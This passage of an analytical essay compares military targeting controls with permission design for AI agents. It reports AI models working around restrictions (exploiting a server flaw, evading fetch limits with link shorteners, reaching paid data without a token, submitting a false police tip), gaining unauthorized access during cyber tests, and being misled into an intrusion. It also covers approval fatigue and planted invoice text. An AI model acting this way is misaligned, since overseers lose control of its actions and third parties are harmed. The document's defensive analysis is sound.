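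A protected list names buckets that the agent must never delete, much as a no-strike list names hospitals. If the list includes 60 percent of the needed buckets that the agent would otherwise delete, the chance of a mistake is 0.2 percent for each deletion, or about 33 percent over 200 deletions. This sounds less impressive than the narrower description, but the engineer can list the most valuable buckets, such as customer records and backups. The storage service has to check the list at the moment of deletion, because a list that is only in the agent's instructions has the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze.

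Reversible deletion gives people time to undo mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. When a user removes a production database, for example, Replit keeps it for seven days before deleting it permanently. The chance of a mistaken deletion remains 63 percent, but if people reverse nine out of ten mistakes in time, the chance of permanently losing at least one needed bucket is about 10 percent.

| Safeguard | At least one mistaken deletion | At least one permanent loss |
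|---|---|---|
| **None** | 63% | 63% |
| **Cap of 20 deletions** | 10% | 10% |
| **Narrower description** | 14% | 14% |
| **Protected list** | 33% | 33% |
| **Reversible deletion** | 63% | 10% |

Seven days may be too short for anyone to notice the loss of a bucket that the finance department opens once a year. Programs that need a bucket can also fail while it is missing, so a reversible mistake can still do harm. The agent must not have permission to empty the trash, because it could then make its mistakes permanent.

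The assumption that mistakes are independent is probably the least realistic part of the example. An agent may misunderstand a naming convention and make the same mistake with every bucket. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that all 200 are wrong and otherwise none are. The average number of mistakes is still one, but any failure now means the company loses everything on the list. The cap is much more valuable in this case, because it limits the loss to 20 buckets and gives somebody a chance to notice before the agent continues.

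Safeguards can also fail together. If they failed independently, using all four would reduce the chance of a permanent loss to less than 0.1 percent. But a team that labels a live bucket "temporary" and then forgets about it probably hasn't put it on the protected list either, and may not notice within a week that it is gone.

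## Whether approving a target amounts to choosing it

Many safeguards for AI agents, like much of military targeting, end with a person reading a proposal and approving it. If the person would have approved any proposal, the software chose the target, so fixing the target in advance does little to limit the software's authority.

For an approval to be a real choice, the approver has to be able to decide either way, for reasons that have to do with the target. That takes:

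- **Information** that would distinguish a good target from a bad one, and that doesn't come only from the software's own label
- **Time** to examine the information
- **Competence** to understand it
- **Alternatives** to approving, such as asking for a newer photograph
- **The power to refuse**, so that a "no" stops the action without ruining the approver's career

A Javelin gunner usually has all five. The American advocacy group ARI focuses on time and information in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), sent to the two armed services committees in Congress. It argues that an operator without enough of both is only rubber-stamping. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the law set a minimum time for the decision.

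### An operator with ten seconds and a user with a prompt

Suppose targeting software marks a vehicle as an enemy missile launcher and gives an operator ten seconds to accept or reject it. With a sharp video image and good training, ten seconds may be enough. If the screen shows only a symbol, the operator has nothing to check the label against, and ten minutes wouldn't help. If the proposed target is a building, the operator would need to find out who uses it now, which could take days. A legal minimum review time helps only if the operator has something to examine and the minimum allows enough time to examine it.

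Refusing may also be harder than it looks, because an operator can blame the software for a bad proposal he accepted. If he rejects a real launcher, it may fire on friendly troops, and everyone will know that he let it go.

The user of a coding agent is better placed to choose. There is no countdown, refusing takes one keystroke, and the user can ask the agent what a command does. Some users can't understand the command, but a professional programmer has nearly everything needed for a real choice. The five conditions only make a choice possible, though, and the programmer may still press "yes" without reading the command.

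Early reports made Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets, a well-known example of people approving targets in seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) think those reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, a commander made much of the choice by setting the threshold, which selected anyone the software scored highly enough to fit a description.

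### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One was a British Tornado that the system had mistaken for a missile. The other, shot down in April, was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

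The crew that fired on the Tornado had the power to refuse, but little else. The label they needed to check was also their main source of information. If the label was right, they could have died waiting for better information.

Crews can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output from their software. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

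Researchers call the first kind of mistake automation bias, which means relying on automation more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence for relying on it.

### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants first practiced telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shapes. In each of ten rounds, they then had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

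Participants switched about 23 percent of the time. After a suggestion from the AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

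Switching isn't always a mistake, though, since the suggestion may be right. In the five practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to follow a well-tested aid, so much of the switching may reflect a lack of competence at the task rather than misplaced trust in AI.

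Kahn and colleagues later gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to check the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between the groups estimates rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

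The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the aid was. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the aid had supposedly been tested extensively, and 4.6 percent when testing was unfinished. For civilians, the difference was negligible. Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't show that it does, and the two surveys were also three years apart.

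Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure looks doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and didn't switch would then count as rejecting correct advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds included AI advice. That comes to about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 used in the calculation.

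Real operators may defer more than these participants did. The participants had to answer before seeing the aid's suggestion, whereas an Apache crew sees the radar's label first. The aid was also wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If targeting software improves, its operators could therefore become less likely to catch the mistakes it still makes.

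### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The US military has confirmed that it used AI in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* quotes its statement that "advanced AI tools" helped it "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds." Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, said AI's role was to support the initial screening of intelligence, according to an opinion piece by Steinhauser (2026).

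Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe a larger role. They write that Central Command used Claude through Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and they cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days. They worry that operators will defer too readily to a model that produces articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

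A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many people can work at once. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff in 2003. If 20 people divided up 1,000 targets and each worked 12 hours, they would have about 14 minutes per target. The military doesn't appear to have published staffing or review times for the Iran campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether approvers had enough time.

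The most heavily criticized strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Erfan (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the death toll at more than 150. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, Iran says at least 168 people died. The Trump administration initially blamed Iran. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, but by late September the United States had neither released the findings nor publicly accepted responsibility.

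Most public information about the cause comes from officials who described the unreleased review to Bloomberg. They said investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the same findings, gives more detail. The United States had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

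None of these accounts establishes whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or how closely anyone examined it before approving the strike. An outdated record could have led to the same attack without any AI.

If the officials' account is right, the approvers lacked information, and more time alone wouldn't have helped. The target was a fixed site that the military could identify long before launch. An officer could have studied its record for an hour and still approved an attack on a school. The staff who relied on Maven to catch old data expected a check that its maker says it didn't provide.

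### The criticism and the Pentagon's position

On September 16, three days before news of the review's findings, a congressional human rights commission held a hearing on military AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists witnesses from organizations including Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. AI is playing a larger part in recommending targets, and people have less time to intervene as a result.

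The Pentagon considers speed an advantage. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators AI's benefits extended to "targeting cycles." Department policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment." David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, defended that standard in Task & Purpose. He distinguished AI that supports the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. But that distinction means little if the people approving targets accept nearly everything the software proposes.

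Some Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to officials cited in a congressional watchdog's report, which Eisner (2026) covers in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software may well be better than busy staff at finding old records, but staff could come to rely on the new check as some had relied on Maven. The House's defense bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* explains. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Ansari (2026) proposed requiring a report to Congress on how the military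 used AI in the Iran strikes. Such a report could settle some open questions about Minab.

### How users approve an agent's actions

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer might approve just as many, so neither figure is proof that users are careless.

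A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see whether the user stops it. Testers in Anthropic's user study caught only 13.6 percent of such commands. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

An approval should make it more likely that a command is safe. Suppose 1 percent of commands are dangerous, and users approve 97 percent of the safe ones and 86.4 percent of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. The share of approved commands that are dangerous is then:

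(0.01 × 0.864) ÷ (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.9 percent

All that clicking reduces the share of dangerous commands from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

People may be more careful with their own work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, and approving the planted command never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own classifier, which did far better.

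Users do seem to think about some requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although some of those rejections are probably about design or taste rather than danger.

Experienced users also supervise differently. jc-aiwiki summarizes an Anthropic study from February 2026, which found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it for at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

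These users may be replacing approval of every step with general monitoring. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of the study, offers a more ordinary explanation for part of the change. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so people who always wanted to give it more independence may have taken a while to change the settings. Interrupting also works only if the user notices a problem in time, and a deletion can finish before anybody reads about it.

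### Should approvals be fewer, or give way to limits?

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often, and only about decisions that matter. The falling catch rate in long sessions and users' readiness to reject plans both support this. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the classifier handle all his coding but switches back when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, and checks each review himself.

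If people review only the most important actions, something has to decide which actions those are, and nobody sees the dangerous ones it misses. Each approval also covers more, so it can leave the agent to choose the specific objects it acts on. Approving less often doesn't guarantee good decisions either. An officer who approved one strike a week could still have approved the Minab strike from the same outdated record.

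The other response is to rely on enforced limits instead of approval. Resilient Cyber argues that approval isn't working as a meaningful safety control. Software can enforce a limit as strictly on the hundredth command as on the first. A production database that rejects an agent's deletions is safe from them even if the user has stopped reading approval requests.

But somebody has to foresee the danger and write the limit, and the software needs correct facts to apply it. A rule against striking schools would have allowed the Minab strike if the database still listed the site as a military facility. A person looking at a current photograph might have noticed the soccer field. People also turn off controls that get in their way. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users have bypassed its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

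The evidence favors enforced limits wherever somebody can state the rule in advance and the software can check it reliably. Approval is most useful when the person sees or knows something the software doesn't. An organization can test whether its approvals are real choices by occasionally planting a bad proposal, as Anthropic did. Airport security already does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags. A military would have to run these tests in exercises, because a fake target in a live queue could get somebody killed.

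## The argument for applying the distinction to AI agents, premise by premise

Approvals and enforced limits both work best when they cover something definite, such as one file or one payment. Lock-on before launch suggests a general rule that a person should fix the target of an AI agent's action before the agent acts, because that limits what the agent can do. The rule depends on five premises that nearly always hold for a Javelin missile but often fail for software.

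No published work appears to compare an agent's permissions with lock-on. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* suggests why such comparisons are scarce. AI researchers talk about alignment and reward hacking, while diplomats talk about norms and humanitarian law, and the two sets of terms are rarely used together.

Burak Oktenli comes closest to this argument in two articles for the Modern War Institute at West Point. One draws lessons for weapons from a 2025 cyberattack that an AI model carried out mostly by itself. The other describes a weapon's "engineering permission state," meaning the actions its software may execute without fresh human input. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme for checking an AI system's authority, including in defense. Under this scheme, software would block any attack outside the mission plan, while the commander and legal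 officer would still judge whether an attack was lawful. These works apply ideas about software permissions to weapons, whereas the lock-on argument applies a distinction from weapons to AI agents.

The argument has five premises:

1. The principal can name the object before the agent acts.
2. The object stays identifiable until the agent acts on it.
3. One release leads to one bounded effect.
4. Limiting the object limits the harm.
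5. The agent neither adds objects nor passes its authority on.

An agent that pays a company's invoices is a good test of all five premises. It may make hundreds of payments, create new records, use other agents and read documents written by strangers.

### Naming the object first

A bookkeeper can tell the agent to pay invoice 4471, but much of the agent's value comes from handling next week's invoices without being prompted, and nobody can identify those in advance.

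Agents also create objects, whereas missiles don't create their targets. In one task, the agent may create a payee record, a draft payment and a report. None of these existed when the bookkeeper gave the instruction, so the bookkeeper couldn't have named them.

The premise is easier to defend if the principal doesn't have to name everything at the start. As with the frozen list of files, the agent can find the invoices and let the bookkeeper choose among them. Software can also record which objects the agent has created and let the agent change only those. This is safe enough for draft reports but not for payee records, because each new payee gives the agent another place to send money.

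Even a search that changes nothing leaves part of the choice to the agent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent gains decision rights by seeking information, because the sources it picks determine what a commander can take into account. If the payment agent searches one mailbox and misses another, the bookkeeper can reject a bad invoice on the list but can't add an invoice the agent never found.

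### Keeping hold of the right object

An invoice number is easier to follow than a heat signature, but it only identifies a file, and the bookkeeper wants to pay the right supplier. If a criminal emails a convincing copy of invoice 4471 with a different bank account, the number matches and the money goes to the criminal. Specifying the supplier's account along with the invoice number prevents this, provided the account on record is genuine.

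The permission should also depend on the facts that justified it. In the second Modern War Institute article, Oktenli proposes that a weapon's authorization lapse if the target track, sensor data or software version changes before the attack. Permission should shrink at once when the evidence gets worse and return only after the evidence has been good for a while. Suppose jamming hides a drone's target and the picture then clears for a second. If one clean reading restored permission to fire, an enemy could influence when the drone fired by switching the jamming on and off.

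The same rule suits the payment agent. If the supplier database goes down, the agent should immediately lose permission to pay, and the first successful reply from the database shouldn't be enough to restore that permission.

An enemy could exploit this caution by jamming constantly, so that the weapon never fires. Oktenli proposes deciding in advance what the weapon may still do with poor information, such as navigate or return to a designated area. The payment agent could likewise keep reading and sorting invoices while the payments wait. Suppliers would be paid late, but the company wouldn't pay accounts it couldn't check.

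### One instruction, many effects

A Javelin gunner who pulls the trigger sends one missile at one tank, but an AI agent told to "pay this month's invoices" may make several hundred tool calls, each of which may look harmless by itself. Writing about weapons in the first Modern War Institute article, Oktenli argues that a control that checks actions one at a time can't detect harm that comes from their sequence.

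Suppose an agent may update supplier details, approve invoices of up to $1,000 and make payments. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent replace a supplier's bank account with a stranger's, approve an invoice and pay it. Over 200 payments, the $1,000 limit would allow a loss of $200,000.

A single action can also have more than one effect. Open Casebook's *Agency*, from an online law textbook, gives the example of a photographer, Pat, who lets a business manager, Anne, deposit checks from publishers. Anne understands that she may not make other agreements on Pat's behalf. Under a line printed on the back of one check, anyone who endorses it releases all claims against the publisher. Anne has permission to endorse the check, but not to give up Pat's claims. An AI agent could face the same problem if the "accept" button it has to click to download an invoice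 also accepts new contract terms.

A running budget like AP2's and a cap on the number of payments repair part of this premise. The company can also give the power to edit supplier details to someone other than the paying agent. Accountants have long separated those duties among human staff for the same reason.

For high-stakes actions, Oktenli would make the system wait for a fixed period and abort unless its authorization is confirmed in time. The wait gives a supervisor time to intervene, but an urgent payment may miss its deadline if no one is available to confirm it.

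### The right object by the wrong route

The fourth premise, that limiting the object limits the harm, has the most direct evidence against it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by its model Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
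- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Most of these behaviors were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In these cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

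In the cases involving a token or a fee, Claude may have been seeking exactly the data its task called for. Limiting it to that data wouldn't have helped, because the problem was how it got the data.

The false tip in Fortune's headline shows another gap. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. A permission that named the page would still have allowed this unless it also limited Claude to reading and barred it from submitting forms.

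The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, and Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. The report is a collection of examples, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's safety documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of its outputs. That is rare, but at 0.01 percent, a company whose agents produced a million outputs a week would have 100 cases a week.

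Anthropic considers an earlier set of incidents much more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that the models had never deviated from trying to solve their assigned exercises, even though they attacked systems that belonged to other people. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

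A defender of the premise could reply that nobody had really limited the object in those tests, because a working limit would have made every other system unreachable. That is a fair answer to the July incidents, but not to the cases where Claude reached data without the required token or fee, because in those cases the principal needed to limit the means as well as the object.

These limits also have to work when the agent has been misled. In the 2025 cyberattack that Oktenli describes, attackers persuaded a model that it was part of an authorized defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion against about 30 organizations. Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make misbehavior like that in the October report less likely. Better training should help, but software outside the model should still enforce the limits.

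Persistence is often useful, though. If a search for a supplier finds nothing, a competent assistant tries another spelling. The agent therefore needs to distinguish an obstacle from a refusal. It can try again later if the bank's server is busy, but if the bank rejects a payment because it needs a second signature, splitting it into two smaller payments would defeat the purpose of the signature. A sensible default is for the agent to stop after any refusal by a person or an access control and report it, unless the principal has already approved another route.

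### Passing authority on

An agent, unlike a missile, can give part of its task to a second agent, which may pass some of it to a third. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that small misunderstandings can spread quickly along such chains. They use "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without critical thought. Current models tend to comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so their zone is wide.

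Suppose the bookkeeper tells agent A to pay the approved invoices by Friday. A asks agent B to clear the unpaid invoices by Friday, and B asks agent C to pay everything marked "open." Each request is close to the one before it, but A left out the word "approved," so C pays an invoice that the company is disputing.

Planted text can add objects in a similar way. An invoice might include a request to settle an affiliated company's balance, and an agent that treats the request as part of its task has extended its own permission.

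One remedy is to let permissions only shrink as agents pass them on. If *G*<sub>A</sub>, *G*<sub>B</sub> and *G*<sub>C</sub> are the sets of actions that each agent may take, then:

*G*<sub>C</sub> ⊆ *G*<sub>B</sub> ⊆ *G*<sub>A</sub>

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The payment service would check C's payment against the bookkeeper's original list, so B's careless wording couldn't make the disputed invoice payable.

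This rule isn't enough for limits on quantity. If A may make 40 payments and gives the same limit to three sub-agents, each can stay within its own limit while the four together make 160. A has to divide the 40 payments among all four, or the payment service has to keep one shared count.

Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to recognize when a request that seems safe is ambiguous enough that they should challenge it or refer it to a person. C might then have caught the missing word. But this depends on C's judgment, and if C asks too often, the people it asks will develop approval fatigue. For payments, the simplest solution may be to let sub-agents read documents but never move money.

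### Agency law

People delegated work long before AI agents existed, usually without naming every object the work would involve. Agency law, mission command and levels of autonomy are alternatives to the lock-on comparison.

| Model | What the principal fixes | What stays open | Who answers for a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency law** | The instructions and objectives | Whatever reasonably serves them | The principal for authorized acts, and a human agent for going beyond them |
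| **Mission command** | The purpose and constraints | The means, and often the objects | The commander |
| **Levels of autonomy** | How closely a person is involved | The objects and the means | The level alone doesn't settle it |

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* is the main summary of the US rules. Under its §2.02, which Open Casebook reprints, an agent may do what the principal asked for or implied, as well as anything "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The test is what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act." Someone hired to drive a package across the country may therefore buy gasoline, but not a new gaming system.

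Authority also changes with circumstances. Under §3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. A human bookkeeper who learns that a supplier never delivered the goods should hold the payment, even if the invoice is on an approved list. The same principle would help with an order to attack tanks that have since scattered.

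Agency law can allow this flexibility partly because human agents risk a personal loss if they exceed their authority. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 on overnight delivery. Choosing a $95 service over a $75 one is probably reasonable if the cheaper service has been unreliable, but an agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

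An AI agent has no money to cover the $50 loss. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under common law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to assign responsibility through agency law, product liability, contracts or legislation, since an AI agent can't pay damages or appear in court. The user may well have to pay the $50 unless a contract puts the loss on the company that supplied the agent.

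That company may not be the only candidate. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts the usual pair of a principal and a human agent with the many parties who shape an AI agent's behavior, including the model's trainer and host, the developer, toolmakers and the user.

The gap is wider when an agent harms someone else. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) explains that human agents are always liable for their own torts (wrongs such as negligence). A principal who authorized the act or accepted it afterward is also liable. The victim of a human agent's mistake may therefore be able to sue both the agent and the principal, but an AI agent can't be sued.

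Onward delegation causes a similar problem. Under §3.15 of the American Law Institute's text, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If agent A is software, the principal can't hold it responsible for agent C. A report cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that current legal doctrine traces harm to a principal who has obligations and from whom victims can seek a remedy. Tracing harm this way becomes much harder if an agent keeps running after losing its connection to any person or company.

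Agency law also covers disloyalty, which the lock-on comparison leaves out. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The agent has cheated the user even though it bought the right item within the price limit.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then looks for engineering solutions, such as interfaces that restrict what an agent can do. It doesn't recommend applying the law directly to software. This seems the right way to use §2.02 as well. Asking what the principal would reasonably want is a good way to choose among permitted actions, but a poor reason to let an agent exceed its limits when nobody can penalize it for guessing wrong.

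### Mission command

Under mission command, the commander explains the intent, sets the acceptable risk and defines the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. This is almost the reverse of naming an object. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Prussian army. For example, a commander might order a unit to keep enemy tanks from crossing a river before dawn. If the tanks head for a different bridge, the unit can follow them without waiting for new orders.

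A company could similarly tell a payment agent to keep important suppliers happy and the bank balance above $20,000. The agent could then ask for an extension or take a discount for early payment, which an agent with a fixed list can't do. It could also stop paying small suppliers who never complain, which might fully serve the stated purpose but probably isn't what the company would want.

The incidents Anthropic describes are a warning about mission command, because the behavior Anthropic calls persistence is pursuing a task by means that nobody approved. Mission command includes rules and constraints, but it also relies on trust and a shared understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues favor adapting it to machines, yet they answer "Yes and No" on whether machines can meet several of its principles.

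*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* separates command, which sets the intent and initial conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as the situation develops. A company could use this division and still limit its agent's authority. The bookkeeper would tell the agent what the payments were for, so it could notice when one no longer made sense, but only the bookkeeper could change the limits.

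Under mission command, the commander remains responsible and accountable for what subordinates do. An army can discipline a reckless human subordinate, but punishing an AI agent would be pointless, so people have to bear all the responsibility. An article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research center, divides that responsibility among operators, designers and mission commanders, and argues that a system's autonomy doesn't exempt anyone. Oktenli points out that this is unfair to the commander if the system acts before anyone can intervene, because the commander is then held responsible for the consequences of a decision they never made.

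### Levels of autonomy

Another approach grades systems by how closely a person is involved. With a human "in the loop," the system acts only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop," it acts by itself under supervision, and with a human "off the loop," nobody is involved. DiNapoli argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that these terms helped with simple, linear systems but are no longer useful now that systems are more complex.

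Another weakness is that the level doesn't indicate how much harm the payment agent could do. The agent could have a human on the loop whether it was allowed to pay one electricity bill or empty the company's account. It may also need several levels in one afternoon, for example if it reads invoices by itself but asks before paying them.

Oktenli avoids this by setting each action's level according to what is at stake. A drone might move or collect more sensor data on its own, but a person would have to authorize a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want stricter controls on actions that are hard to undo, such as trading shares or deleting a database, than on drafting an email.

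An agent's level of autonomy also doesn't determine who is responsible for its mistakes. If an agent makes a bad payment in two seconds, its supervisor is formally on the loop but has no chance to stop it. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 doesn't relax people's duties as autonomy increases, and requires appropriate care from everyone who authorizes, directs or operates autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

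### A grant for paying invoices

A better grant would start with named objects and add the limits that the five premises take for granted. Here is one for an invented company, whose bookkeeper signs a new grant every Monday:

| Term | What the grant allows |
|---|---|
| **Who selects** | The bookkeeper, from a list the agent prepares, after checking each invoice against the company's orders |
| **Discrete set** | 38 invoices, each with a fixed number, supplier, amount and bank account |
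| **Permitted means** | Reading invoices and orders, and making bank transfers through one payment service |
| **Area** | The company's supplier account, and no other account |
| **Time** | From Monday at 2 p.m. to Wednesday at 5 p.m. |
| **Number of actions** | One payment per invoice, for a total of $61,400 |
| **Protected objects** | Payroll and tax accounts, suppliers' bank details and the payment log |
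| **Onward delegation** | A sub-agent may read scanned invoices but can't make payments |
| **When to stop and ask** | A refusal, a changed invoice, a request for new bank details, or any sign that the company no longer owes the money |

The 38 invoices are a discrete set in the directive's sense. "All invoices under $5,000" would be a type, and anyone who could get an invoice into the system could add to it.

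Suppose an email announces that a supplier has changed banks. The agent may treat the email as genuine, but the payment service will send money only to the account named in the grant. So the agent has to ask the bookkeeper, who can call the supplier on a number the company already had.

Suppose the bank refuses a $9,000 payment because anything over $5,000 needs a second signature. The agent can't split it into two payments of $4,500, because the grant allows one payment per invoice for the exact amount. The same rule helps if the connection fails and the agent can't tell whether a payment went through. If the agent tries again, the payment service checks the invoice number and won't pay the same invoice twice.

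These limits sometimes cost money. If a supplier offers 2 percent off a $4,000 invoice for payment by Tuesday night, the agent can't take the discount because the grant fixes the amount, so the company loses $80 if the bookkeeper is away.

Some bills are so regular that selecting each one would waste the bookkeeper's time. The grant could also let the agent pay the electricity company once a month, up to $1,300, using the account on file. This is a descriptive permission, since the bill doesn't exist yet, but the agent can lose at most $1,300 a month.

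The payment service can enforce nearly all the terms that apply to payments, but the last row of the table depends partly on the agent's judgment. Software can easily detect a changed amount, but it takes some understanding to realize that an email about broken tiles means the company may not owe the money. Agency law's question of what the principal would reasonably want is useful here. It is also relatively safe, because the agent's answer can stop a payment but can't authorize one outside the list.

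The company also has to decide who answers for mistakes. If the bookkeeper selected a fake invoice, the company bears the loss and the bookkeeper has to explain the choice. If the payment service sent money outside the grant, the company may have a claim against the provider. If the agent ignored the email about the tiles, the company will probably bear the loss unless its contract with the agent's supplier provides otherwise. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a record of each payment, the grant that allowed it and the person who signed the grant. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar record for weapons, showing who authorized each attack and under what authority.
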